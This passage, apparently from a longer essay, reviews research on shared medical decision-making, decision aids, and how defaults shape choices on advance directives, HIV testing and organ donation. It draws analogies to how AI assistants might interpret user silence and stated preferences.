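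Doctors seem to find option talk the easiest part. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation* describes meetings where specialists discussed a cancer patient's treatment with the patient in the room. Option talk made up 78% of the classified remarks, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. Some imbalance is natural because explaining chemotherapy takes longer than saying that there is a choice. But the professionals never explicitly invited patients to join in, though this would have taken only one sentence, and they usually listed a single option.

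### What decision aids change

A *patient decision aid* is a booklet, video or website that states the decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a 2024 Cochrane systematic review led by Dawn Stacey, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

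| Outcome | With a decision aid | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0–100) | 11.9 points higher | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0–100) | 10.0 points lower | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values (0–100) | 7.9 points lower | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | Moderate |
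| Regret about the decision | No difference | High |

The two "feeling" scores are parts of a scale for *decisional conflict*, which is the discomfort of being unsure what to choose.

Of these results, the match between values and choice comes closest to measuring whether patients got what they wanted. If 40 out of 100 patients would otherwise have made an informed choice that fitted their values, a ratio of 1.75 would raise the number to 70. The reviewers were only moderately confident in this result because just 21 of the trials contributed to it. The measure also depends on how informed patients were, so some of the improvement may come from patients knowing more about a choice they would have made anyway.

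The finding on regret is reassuring, but regret is a poor measure of whether a decision was good, because a patient who never hears about an alternative has little to regret. Susan, the 78-year-old in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, regretted her breast surgery only after a friend told her about hormone therapy. Better-informed patients have more to compare their choice with, so they could make better decisions and still report similar regret to other patients.

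Much less is known about the effects on health. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, points out that none of the trials measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences. A trial that did so might check whether men with early prostate cancer who chose regular monitoring over surgery to avoid incontinence did avoid it. There is also too little evidence to tell whether patients stick to the treatment they choose.

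More recent trials suggest the benefit depends on what patients would have been told without the aid. In *A randomized controlled trial to evaluate innovative decision support*, which was about preventing falls, average decisional conflict was 27 with the support and 39 without it. *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid* also reports less conflict, among patients deciding what to do about small lung growths.

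By contrast, *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* found that its aid did not reduce conflict. Women in both groups already felt well informed, with low scores of 18 and 19 on the scale for feeling uninformed. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* found that patients' average conflict score fell from 57 to 10 after ordinary counselling, and from 43 to 9 when counselling included an aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference to patients, though only 23 of them had used it. The benefit seems to come from a clear explanation, and a booklet seems useful mainly for patients who would not otherwise get that explanation.

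### Whether doctors can learn to ask

Giving patients a booklet is easier than changing how doctors talk. *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* (Cochrane, 2018), led by France Légaré, covers 87 studies of training, reminders, leaflets and combinations of these, with 45,641 patients and 3,113 professionals. The reviewers could not tell whether any of these methods worked, because the certainty of the evidence was low or very low.

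When researchers trained or reminded professionals, outside observers rated the consultations 0.70 standard deviations higher for shared decision-making than usual care, a fairly large difference. Patients' own ratings rose by only 0.03, which is close to zero. The ratings come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. Patients may have given high ratings to begin with, leaving little room for improvement, or professionals may have learned to do what observers count without making patients feel more involved.

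Family doctors have also been slow to change their habits. *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making* reviews 29 studies that used OPTION, a checklist observers use to score how far a doctor involves the patient. Before any training or other help, average scores were about 22% in studies published before 2012 and 19% in studies from 2013 onwards. Scores improved when researchers introduced decision aids or training, but remained well short of the maximum. In the trial reported in *Shared decision making and patient-centeredness*, training doctors did not make patients with poorly controlled diabetes feel more involved. If anything, the patients felt less involved as the study went on.

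*Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* (Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Danish trial of the three-talk model combined with a decision aid. The researchers randomly assigned 20 surgeons either to continue as usual or to receive three hours of training and use a booklet during consultations. The 581 patients had severe arthritis of the hip or knee. A week after the consultation, the researchers tested patients' knowledge and asked which treatment they preferred. After six months, they checked which treatment each patient had received. The trial counted a decision as good if the patient was well informed and got the preferred treatment. In the booklet group, 43% of patients met this definition, compared with 44% in the other group.

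Patients in the booklet group were less likely to be scheduled for surgery, at an estimated 65% against 87%. Six months later the gap had narrowed to 79% against 88%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the conversation let some patients say they would rather wait. But knee patients in the booklet group reported better health at the start, and the surgeons who helped recruit patients knew which method they would be using. The groups may therefore have differed in how badly they needed an operation.

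The measure is a little harsh because Pedersen and colleagues counted patients who were unsure what they wanted, about one in seven, as not having received their preferred treatment. Being unsure after an honest account of a difficult choice hardly means the conversation failed.

### Wanting to know and wanting to decide

Shared decision-making can suit patients who want to be consulted but don't want to make the final decision. In a survey of 2,765 American adults conducted alongside the 2002 General Social Survey, 96% preferred doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion, but 52% preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. In a later survey of 1,068 adults, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Most patients want more info for shared decision making*, 90% wanted doctors to offer them options and not only a recommendation.

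The same gap appears in surveys elsewhere. Büdenbender, Köther and colleagues (2023), in *When attitudes and beliefs get in the way of shared decision‐making*, surveyed 434 patients at a German urology clinic. On scales from 0 to 100, the patients' wish for information averaged 95.9 and their wish to make decisions averaged 44.8. The correlation between the two was 0.04, but that figure exaggerates their independence. Nearly everyone wanted as much information as possible, so that score varied too little to correlate strongly with the other.

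*Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence that people can want information without wanting control. The researchers asked 328 cancer patients in Guangzhou separately about receiving information, discussing the options and controlling the decision. About 73% strongly wanted information, 74% discussion and 37% control. For 42% of patients, the three answers did not all match, so their preferences could not have been accurately described by their answer to a single question about how involved they wanted to be.

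The share of patients who want to decide also varies widely between groups. The table compares hospital patients in *Patients’ Preference for Participation in Medical Decision-Making*, a Swiss study, with cancer patients in *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology* and kidney recipients in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*.

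| Patients | Prefer to decide | Prefer to share | Prefer the doctor to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss hospital patients | 15% | 62% | 22% |
| People with digestive cancers | 8% | 43% | 49% |
| People with a failing kidney transplant | 48% | 44% | 8% |

The kidney recipients had probably lived with their illness for years, which may explain why so many wanted to decide. Culture may matter too. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, a study in Ethiopia, 83% of people with chronic diseases agreed that the care provider should make the important decisions.

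The same person can want different roles in different decisions. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment among women* reports that, of 246 women asked about two imagined situations, only 2% wanted to hand a decision about fertility treatment to the doctor, but 41% wanted to hand over a decision about chest pain. They had all been through an unsuccessful cycle of fertility treatment, so they knew a lot about it and had strong feelings about what to do next. Few would have known much about heart disease, and chest pain may leave little time to learn.

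### Asking how to be asked

Since people differ so much, a doctor can ask a patient how they would like to make the decision. The doctor might say, "I can explain both treatments and leave you to choose, or I can tell you which I'd recommend." An assistant planning a trip can ask whether the user wants it to pick the hotels or show a shortlist, and the answer can replace many later questions.

Asking patients what role they want in decisions is better than guessing, because doctors don't reliably give them that role. In *Congruence between patients’ preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, an average of 60% of patients felt they had played the role they preferred. The others generally wanted more say than they got.

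However, the same review found that people prefer a more passive role when asked about medical decisions in general than when asked about particular treatment options. Someone who tells an assistant "just handle my travel" may be thinking of train times and still want to choose where their parents will stay. So it is better to ask about a particular kind of decision and mention what is at stake.

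Patients may also want to hand over the decision because they believe they are supposed to be passive. Büdenbender and colleagues measured how far patients agreed with statements such as one that making their own decisions would offend the doctor. Such beliefs partly explained why some groups wanted a smaller role. Despite their lukewarm answers about making decisions, the same patients averaged 5.4 out of 6 when asked whether they intended to take part in the decision that day. A doctor who says that the patient's view would help may therefore get a different answer from one who asks only who should decide.

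Other patients who ask their doctor to decide mean it. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* (2022) argues that competent patients should be allowed to appoint their doctor to decide for them. It cites an American survey of just over 2,000 people with chronic conditions, in which 69% preferred to leave decisions about their care to their doctor, and other work suggesting that people become less willing to decide as they get sicker. When an exhausted and frightened patient asks the doctor to decide, agreeing would respect their wishes better than refusing.

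A doctor who makes the decision still needs to know what the patient cares about. A surgeon choosing between two operations for a violinist cannot choose well without knowing that she plays the violin. So it makes sense to want a doctor to ask your opinion and then make the final decision, as many Americans in the 2002 survey did. Similarly, a user who says "you pick the hotel" has not told the assistant whether anyone in the party uses a wheelchair.

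### Whether there is time

Doctors often say they have no time to ask patients what they prefer. Cochrane's review of decision aids found that using one during the consultation added an average of 1.5 minutes, based on eight studies with 2,702 participants. When patients used the aid beforehand, consultations were three minutes shorter on average, but that result comes from only 420 people and is compatible with anything from nearly eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer. It also leaves out the time patients spent at home reading the booklet or watching the video.

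An extra 1.5 minutes is a fair amount for a family doctor. Consultations in the review of general practitioners averaged 13 minutes, so it would add about 12%, or half an hour over 20 consultations. In the Danish trial, the training and booklet together added 3.9 minutes to consultations that usually took 25.5. Longer appointments may have more room for the extra conversation. *The impact of shared decision-making on the treatment of anxiety* describes two trials that found no change in length. In one, visits averaged 44 minutes with a decision aid and 48 without.

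Time is short in some clinics. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* (2026) reports that discussions about whether to have lung screening can last as little as 57 seconds, and that doctors short of time may mention the benefits and leave out more complicated matters. But lack of time cannot fully explain doctors' habits. Across the studies of general practitioners, longer consultations did not have significantly higher OPTION scores. Elwyn and colleagues consider doctors' attitudes a harder obstacle than lack of time.

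When time is short, it makes sense for doctors to be selective about which decisions they discuss with patients. Few of a doctor's daily decisions are both important and dependent on the patient's preferences, and spending an extra two minutes on those is easier to justify than discussing every decision. Asking a question takes an AI assistant almost no time, so it has less reason to notice how much of the user's time it is taking.

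### Whether choosing is a burden

Some patients find it upsetting to learn that there is a choice. Elwyn and colleagues acknowledge that patients can become anxious and fear that the doctor will leave them to decide alone. They think shared decision-making solves this problem, because the doctor stays involved and the patient need not take full responsibility. The conversation should go that way, but a hurried doctor may list two treatments and ask which one the patient wants, without offering that support.

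The trials of decision aids give some support to the optimistic view. Besides the finding on regret, Jordan notes that no study found more emotional distress among patients who used an aid. But these results are averages, so they could miss a small group who found the choice very hard if many others felt relieved. People who dread making decisions may also be less likely to join a trial about making them. So the evidence is a good reason to offer most patients a choice, but a weaker reason to press one on somebody who has already asked the doctor to decide.

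### Who benefits

Shared decision-making could also widen inequalities between patients. It favours people who read easily, feel confident with doctors and can say what they want, and many decision aids are long, detailed websites. Durand, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) described this concern in *Do Interventions Designed to Support Shared Decision-Making Reduce Health Inequalities* and looked for evidence of it in 19 studies, with 4,505 participants, of attempts to involve disadvantaged patients, such as people who were poor or had difficulty reading.

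The attempts helped these patients, with a moderate average benefit in the ten studies whose results could be combined. Seven studies compared disadvantaged patients with better-off or more literate ones, and overall the disadvantaged patients seemed to gain more. Durand and colleagues urge caution because the studies were small and mostly of low quality. Nearly half of the methods tested were designed for disadvantaged groups, with simpler language or more suitable examples. The results are therefore encouraging for carefully adapted materials, but they are much weaker evidence about an ordinary hospital website.

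*Equity in Choosing Wisely and beyond* (2024) reports that people with lower health literacy were less likely to ask about a treatment's risks, costs and alternatives, and more inclined to follow a low-value plan without further questions. A list of suggested questions and a short video worked about equally well regardless of how well people could understand health information, so the gap remained. Patients with lower health literacy lose most when doctors explain only what patients ask about, so doctors should raise the options themselves.

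Using education to decide whom to ask would be a mistake. Among the Guangzhou cancer patients, 93% of those with a university degree strongly wanted information, compared with 37% of those who had only been to primary school. A doctor who relied on that difference would usually be right about the graduates, but would give too little information to more than a third of the least educated patients, who are also the least likely to ask for it.

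## How defaults change medical choices

A doctor who asks a patient to choose must also decide what happens if the patient doesn't answer. Consent forms, test offers and donor registers all have a default, and changing it can affect what people choose even when every option stays open. This makes their choices harder to interpret, because a patient who keeps the option already selected on a form may want it or may have kept it only because it was the default.

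### Effort, implied advice and reference points

Researchers usually give three reasons why people tend to keep a default. One is that departing from it takes effort. People have to notice the default, think about the alternatives and do something, such as fill in a form. Some of this effort is emotional. Deciding what should happen to your organs means thinking about your own death, which you can avoid by doing nothing.

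Another explanation is that patients take the default as advice. A patient who finds "no feeding tube" already ticked may conclude that doctors think feeding tubes are a bad idea for people in their condition.

The last reason is that people use the default as a reference point, and dislike losing something more than they like gaining something of equal value. Suppose a form starts with comfort care, which puts relief from pain ahead of living longer. Switching to life-extending care then feels like giving up comfort. If the form starts with life-extending care, switching to comfort care feels like giving up time. Both forms offer the same two options, but switching feels like a loss from either default, so people tend to keep the one they were given.

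Each explanation implies something different about a person who keeps the default. If they keep it because switching takes effort, they may want something else, but not enough to act. If they read the default as advice, they may have no view of their own and be trusting whoever designed the form. If they use the default as a reference point, they may sincerely prefer it, but would have preferred the alternative if that had been the default.

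### Ticked boxes on end-of-life forms

An *advance directive* is a document in which people record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) tested defaults on real directives. Their 132 patients were at least 50 years old and had incurable diseases of the chest, such as lung cancer. Each patient received one of three forms at random. One had comfort care marked with an X, another had life extension marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a marked choice by crossing it out and initialling another.

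| Form | Chose comfort care (patients who completed the form) | Chose comfort care (all patients given the form) |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care marked | 77% | 50% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 47% |
| Life extension marked | 43% | 31% |

The last column counts everyone who never returned a form as not choosing comfort care. Halpern and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, since losing a form is not a decision about treatment. By this count, pre-marking comfort care made almost no difference compared with leaving the form unmarked, but pre-marking life extension still led many fewer people to choose comfort care. The unmarked form also listed comfort care first, which may have led more people to choose it.

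After the forms came back, a researcher phoned the patients, explained how the three versions differed, read their choices back to them and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 did. One of them only named a different person to make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form, so nobody changed a treatment choice. Two months later, patients in all three groups rated their satisfaction with their planning above 4.5 out of 5 on average.

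Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preference about end-of-life care. On this view, people work out a preference when asked, and the form influences what they choose. This is plausible, because people rarely face such choices and have little chance to learn from experience.

The phone call supports this view less than it seems to, because the call had a default too. The patients had already signed their forms in front of witnesses or a notary, and their choices would stand unless they asked for a change. That default might explain why few patients changed their choices.

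The call does suggest that patients were not just following implied advice. The nurse had told them at the start that their form would be chosen at random, and the researcher later told them exactly what the default had been. A randomly assigned default is not a doctor's recommendation. Patients may have missed this when they filled in the form, but they could hardly have missed it during the call.

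Halpern also led a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in two Pennsylvania health systems. Among patients who returned valid forms, 64% chose comfort care when it was the default, 49% when there was no default and 38% when life extension was the default. But over a median follow-up of 18 months, the default made no detectable difference to the care patients received or to their quality of life. The groups had similar hospital and intensive care admissions, places of death and hospital costs.

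One possible reason is that only about half the patients returned a valid form. Across everyone in the trial, 34% of those given the comfort default and 22% of those given the life-extension default chose comfort care. A 12-percentage-point gap in the choices on the forms could easily be too small to show up in hospital records, especially since a directive matters only once the patient can't make their own medical decisions.

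Another possible reason is that patients and families give less weight to a choice made under a default. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) asked 1,706 people to imagine being a patient or the patient's spouse. Those in the patient role filled in a directive, with or without comfort care as the default. Later, patients and spouses decided about life-sustaining treatment when there was a reason to stay alive longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter. The default made patients more likely to choose comfort care, but it also made both patients and spouses more likely to override the directive later.

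This extra overriding happened only when the patient had gone along with the default. If the patient had rejected the default and asked for life-sustaining treatment, participants showed no sign of trusting the choice less than one made on a plain form. The experiment didn't involve real dying patients, so families at a bedside may behave differently. Still, the participants' reasoning was sound, because crossing out a ticked box takes more conviction than leaving it ticked.

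Defaults also affected the choices of patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Shandong, China. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, gave advance directive forms to 179 of these patients. When comfort care was the default, 33% chose it, compared with 16% on a form that listed it first but had no default. When life extension was the default, 66% chose it, compared with 37% on the matching form with no default.

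The doubling for comfort care is only 14 people against seven, so it could be due to chance. On the unmarked forms, 58% of patients chose life extension when comfort care was listed first, but only 37% did when life extension was listed first, which is odd because people usually favor the first option. The comparison between the two marked forms is more convincing, since 66% chose life extension when it was the default and 33% when comfort care was. But the patients knew their answers would not affect their treatment, so they had less reason to think hard than the patients in Pennsylvania.

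Without a default, far fewer patients chose comfort care in Shandong than in Pennsylvania. So even if a default shifts choices by a similar amount in two places, the choices may still differ widely between them.

A form's wording can still influence people's choices when it has no default. *End-of-Life Preferences* (Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi, 2023) asked 801 people in the UK to choose between the same two kinds of care, with neither option ticked in advance. When the form described comfort care as relief from pain, 84% chose it. When the form added that this meant refusing treatment, as British forms do, 65% chose it.

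### One sentence in an emergency department

Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues tested how defaults affect a decision patients had to make on the spot. Staff in a San Francisco emergency department told 4,800 patients that the hospital was offering everyone a rapid HIV test, then added one of three sentences chosen at random. I.M. Matters' *Patients more likely to accept ‘opt-out’ HIV screening in ED* (2016) gives the results.

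| Offer | What staff said | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The patient could tell staff if they wanted a test | 38.0% |
| Active choice | "Would you like a test today?" | 51.3% |
| Opt-out | "You will be tested unless you decline" | 65.9% |

The middle offer is close to a *required choice*, in which there is no default and the person must choose before anything happens. Asking patients directly raised acceptance by 13 percentage points over leaving them to request the test, and announcing the test raised it by another 15. An editorial published with the trial called the opt-in offer unrealistic, because few clinicians would mention a test without asking whether the patient wanted it. The 15-point gap is therefore a better guide to how much acceptance would rise if a hospital presumed patients wanted the test instead of asking them.

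Physical effort can't explain much of this, because patients had no form to fill in and could refuse with one word. But refusing can be awkward when a staff member has just announced what is going to happen. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Get More People to Take HIV Tests*, the researchers worried that some patients in the opt-out group wanted to decline but were afraid to say so, and thought the direct question was the best guide to what people wanted. aidsmap's *Opt-out approach can boost HIV testing rates* adds that acceptance varied widely depending on who made the offer, even though all staff were supposed to follow a script.

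The trial also tested cash incentives. *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing* (Montoy, Dow and Kaplan, 2018) reports results for 8,715 patients, some of whom were offered $1, $5 or $10 to take the test. Offering $10 raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, while $1 made almost no difference. Changing the wording of the offer from opt-in to opt-out raised acceptance by 24 points, more than the $10 payment did.

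Some patients had firmer preferences than others. Among patients offered no cash, the opt-out wording had a smaller effect on those at high risk of HIV, perhaps because more of them had already thought about testing. Many patients refused testing even when they received both the opt-out wording and an offer of $10.

A default can also fail badly. *Opt-out of Voluntary HIV Testing* (Chua, Leo and colleagues, 2012) found that when a hospital in Singapore introduced opt-out HIV testing for adult inpatients, 79% of the 41,543 eligible patients opted out. However, a systematic review, *HIV Testing Uptake According to Opt-In, Opt-Out or Risk-Based Testing Approaches*, found higher uptake overall with opt-out offers. It cites an earlier review of emergency departments in which uptake was 44% with opt-out offers and 19% with opt-in ones.

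### Presumed consent to organ donation

Under *presumed consent*, the law treats adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have opted out. Under *explicit consent*, they are donors only if they have opted in.

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein made the case for presumed consent famous in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new American state. When the state treated residents as non-donors unless they opted in, 42% agreed to be donors. When it treated them as donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. With no default, 79% agreed. People could switch with one click, so physical effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

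Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Only 12% of Germans had opted in as donors, while 99.98% of Austrians counted as donors because they had not opted out. Attitudes to donation probably don't differ that much between two neighbouring countries. Most people in both had kept the default.

The gap in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for differences such as religion and the quality of transplant services, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of deceased donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Even this estimate could be too high, because countries with presumed consent may differ from the others in ways they could not measure.

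Studying countries that changed their law avoids some of this problem. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after they switched to presumed consent. The odds of donation were rising by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law, and the switch did not add to this. The best estimate of its effect was a fall of 1.7%, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise.

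Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) are more positive. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, they reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time, and concluded that consent, donation and transplant rates are all higher under presumed consent, though it is only one of many factors. *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* examined countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 and found a small average rise in deceased donors that could be due to chance.

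Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat the underlying trend. If donation grows by 2.7% a year anyway, it will be about 14% higher after five years, and researchers who simply compare rates before and after a new law will attribute all of that growth to the law. Dallacker and colleagues argue that earlier studies that tracked donation over time did not allow for this, but they themselves had usable data for only five of the 39 countries with presumed consent. The evidence makes a large average effect unlikely, but a country that also improves its hospitals and trains more staff might still benefit. Spain, which has the world's highest donation rate, adopted presumed consent in 1979, but its rate began to rise only ten years later, after it had set up a national network of transplant coordinators.

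Families are probably the main reason that changing the default does so little. In many countries with presumed consent, including Chile, Sweden and Wales, doctors will not remove organs if the family refuses. The family wants to know what the dead person would have wanted, but can infer very little from the fact that he never opted out. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one.

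England's experience fits this explanation. England adopted presumed consent, legally termed deemed consent, on 20 May 2020. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2025) lists 1,207 deceased donors in England in the year to March 2022 and 1,189 in the year to March 2025. Figures on families' decisions cover the whole UK, where every nation now has a similar law. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reports that the share of families agreeing to donation fell from 69% in 2020/21 to 57% in 2025/26. In 2025/26, families refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases where the law presumed consent. Almost 90% of families supported donation when they knew that their relative had wanted to donate.

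These figures do not show that the law reduced donation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* points out that the law took effect in England at the start of the COVID pandemic, which makes its impact hard to measure. The gap between 45% and almost 90% is also not entirely due to families knowing what their relative wanted, since people who register as donors probably come from families that were already more favourable to donation. But families refused in more than half of the cases where they had only silence to go on, which they would not have done if they had treated silence as good evidence of a wish to donate.

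### The average effect across many studies

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in areas such as health, consumer products and the environment, with about 74,000 participants in total. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing an option. That is close to the gap between the opt-in and opt-out offers in the HIV trial. The effect varied a lot between studies and was larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo, which supports the explanations based on implied advice and reference points.

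Defaults are a kind of *nudge*, a change in how options appear that leaves people free to choose any of them. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. The true average may be smaller because studies with striking results are more likely to appear in journals, a problem called *publication bias*. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias, the average fell to 0.04, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

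This is a serious objection to claims about nudges in general, but it does not show that defaults have no effect. The data mixed defaults with much weaker methods, such as reminders and redesigned labels, and some methods can work well even if the average effect is near zero. Montoy and colleagues also registered their HIV trial, and its opt-in and opt-out groups differed by 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three and a half. Selective publication can't produce a result like that in a single large trial, though it can make such results look more typical than they are.

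It is more doubtful that defaults change what eventually happens to people. In the HIV trial, patients who accepted a test got it within hours, so the default directly affected their care. With end-of-life forms and organ donation, months or years pass before the choice is acted on and other people get a say, so much of the effect disappears.

### Why a low opt-out rate proves little

The fact that few people reject a default doesn't show that it matches what they want. Few Austrians opt out of organ donation, but if Austria had presumed that nobody wanted to donate, most people would probably have left that default alone too, and the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that they didn't want to donate.

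The number of objections depends on how many people dislike the default and how many of them say so. Suppose an assistant that prepares weekly reports starts sending a copy to each user's manager, and mentions this at the end of a message. Out of 100 users, 70 are happy with this and 30 are not. The table shows what happens if different shares of the unhappy users object.

| Unhappy users who object | Objections | Silent users | Silent users who are happy |
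|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 73 | 96% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 82% |
| 10% | 3 | 97 | 72% |

The assistant's guess is equally good in all three rows, although the last row looks the most successful because it has the fewest objections. Silence in that row is almost no evidence that a user is happy. The developer could have expected 70% of users to be happy before the message was sent, and a user's silence raises that only to 72%.

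The HIV trial gives a rough idea of how much can be inferred from a patient's silence. Suppose that a direct question reveals what patients want, and that everyone who would say yes to it also accepts the opt-out offer. Then about 49% of patients did not want a test, but only 34% refused one when staff announced it, so about 70% of the unwilling patients refused. Of the patients who accepted the test, roughly 22% would have said no to a direct question.

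The patients were in a good position to object because a person stood in front of them, said in one short sentence what would happen, and waited. If an assistant puts its assumption in the fourth paragraph of a reply, a much smaller share of unhappy users will probably object.

### When an assistant treats silence as agreement

An assistant can rely on a user's silence in at least two ways. It can act unless the user objects, as in "I'll send this to the client at five unless you tell me not to". It can also infer a preference, for example by recording that a user likes something because they have never complained about it.

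If the user is in a meeting until six, the message to the client goes out without them seeing the warning. Their silence is then no evidence of what they wanted, since they would have been silent either way. The same is true when a user never reads a stated assumption, so an assistant should not treat the lack of a reply as confirmation.

An assistant that learns from a user's silence can mistake its own guess for a known preference. Suppose it books an aisle seat because most travellers like one, and the user doesn't object. After six flights, its memory lists aisle seats as the user's preference, even though the user has never chosen a seat. The six silences are not six independent pieces of evidence, because whatever kept the user quiet the first time probably kept them quiet afterwards.

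An assistant can arguably rely on silence for small matters. A user who has noticed the aisle seat and could change it with one tap presumably doesn't mind it much. If people don't object because of the effort involved, keeping the default usually harms them less than the trouble of changing it would. This argument doesn't apply to users who never noticed the choice or who assumed the assistant had a good reason for it. It also fails when objecting is harder than it looks, as it may have been for patients who did not want to contradict hospital staff.

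Silence also means different things from different people. If a user corrects the assistant several times a week, their silence about a seat is fairly good evidence that they are content with it. Another user may never correct anything, so their silence is weaker evidence. An assistant that learns only from corrections will gradually adapt to users who complain, while the rest keep getting the defaults.

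An assistant can avoid some of these mistakes by recording where a preference came from. It should treat "The user asked for an aisle seat" and "I chose an aisle seat and the user said nothing" as separate kinds of entry. One request for a window seat should outweigh any number of entries of the second kind. People in the experiment by Cloughesy and colleagues made much the same distinction. Compared with choices on a plain form, they were more likely to override choices that matched the default, but apparently no more likely to override choices that went against the default.

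Developers can also use the method of the medical trials to test whether a user's silence is evidence of a preference. They could randomly give some users a summary at the top of each long answer and others a summary at the end. If nearly everyone keeps the version they get, a user's failure to object is very weak evidence of which one they prefer. To find out, the developers would have to ask some users directly, with neither version already selected.

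## Choosing between a majority default, a protective default and a required choice

Judges deal with unstated preferences when a contract leaves out a term, such as what happens if a delivery is late. A court may have to supply that term, and it usually chooses a majority default, which saves people from writing down what nearly all of them want.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply a term that at least one party would dislike. They called such a term a *penalty default*, and its purpose is to make the party who knows more speak up before signing.

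One example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier delivered the shaft several days late to the engineers who were to copy it. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits because it could not have foreseen them. Most customers lose little from a late parcel. If carriers owed everyone full damages, a miller with a lot at stake would have no reason to say so, and the carrier couldn't tell which parcels needed special care. Because customers bear unusual losses under the court's rule, the miller has a reason to mention them and pay for faster service.

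Another example is American sales law, where a court will fill in a reasonable price if a contract for goods leaves it out, but will normally refuse to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. In effect, the default quantity is zero, which can't be what most parties want when they sign a contract. Ayres and Gertner's explanation is that the parties can state a quantity much more easily than a court can work it out afterwards.

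A penalty default aimed at users would usually be a bad idea, even though they know more than the assistant about what they want. If an assistant booked the worst hotel in town for anyone who forgot to give a budget, most users would never learn about the rule, so they would suffer the penalty without changing what they say. The zero-quantity rule is more useful. If someone writes "buy some shares in Toyota", the assistant should buy none until they give an amount. The user loses little and can see at once what to add.

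Penalty defaults make more sense when the assistant knows more than the user, as it often does about fees and conditions. If the company behind an assistant had to refund any cancellation fee the assistant didn't mention before booking, the company would have a reason to make sure the assistant mentioned fees, and users wouldn't have to know to ask about them.

### When it is better to make people choose

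A required choice also gets people to state their preference, but without the threat of a bad outcome. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied one at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the company's 401(k) retirement savings plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then replaced the form with a telephone number that employees could call to join.

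Employees who had to return the form had an enrolment rate 28 percentage points higher three months after starting work. On average, they immediately chose savings rates that later recruits took up to 30 months to reach. The company changed other features of the plan at the same time, but Carroll and colleagues think those changes made joining more attractive to later recruits, so the form's true effect may have been larger.

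Reminding people may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues also looked at a retirement savings survey that researchers had mailed to 1,503 employees of another company who had not joined its plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. Only 123 people answered, but there is no sign that thinking about their savings led them to act.

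The researchers used a mathematical model to work out when a required choice is better than a default. Let *s* be the savings rate that would be best for an employee, and *d* the default rate. Until the employee changes the rate, they lose

*L* = κ(*s* − *d*)²

in each period, where κ measures how much a given gap hurts. Changing the rate has a cost, *c*, which varies from one period to the next because people are busier at some times than others. Finally, β is the weight that the employee gives to future losses compared with immediate ones. Someone with β = 1 weighs them equally, and someone with a lower β tends to procrastinate.

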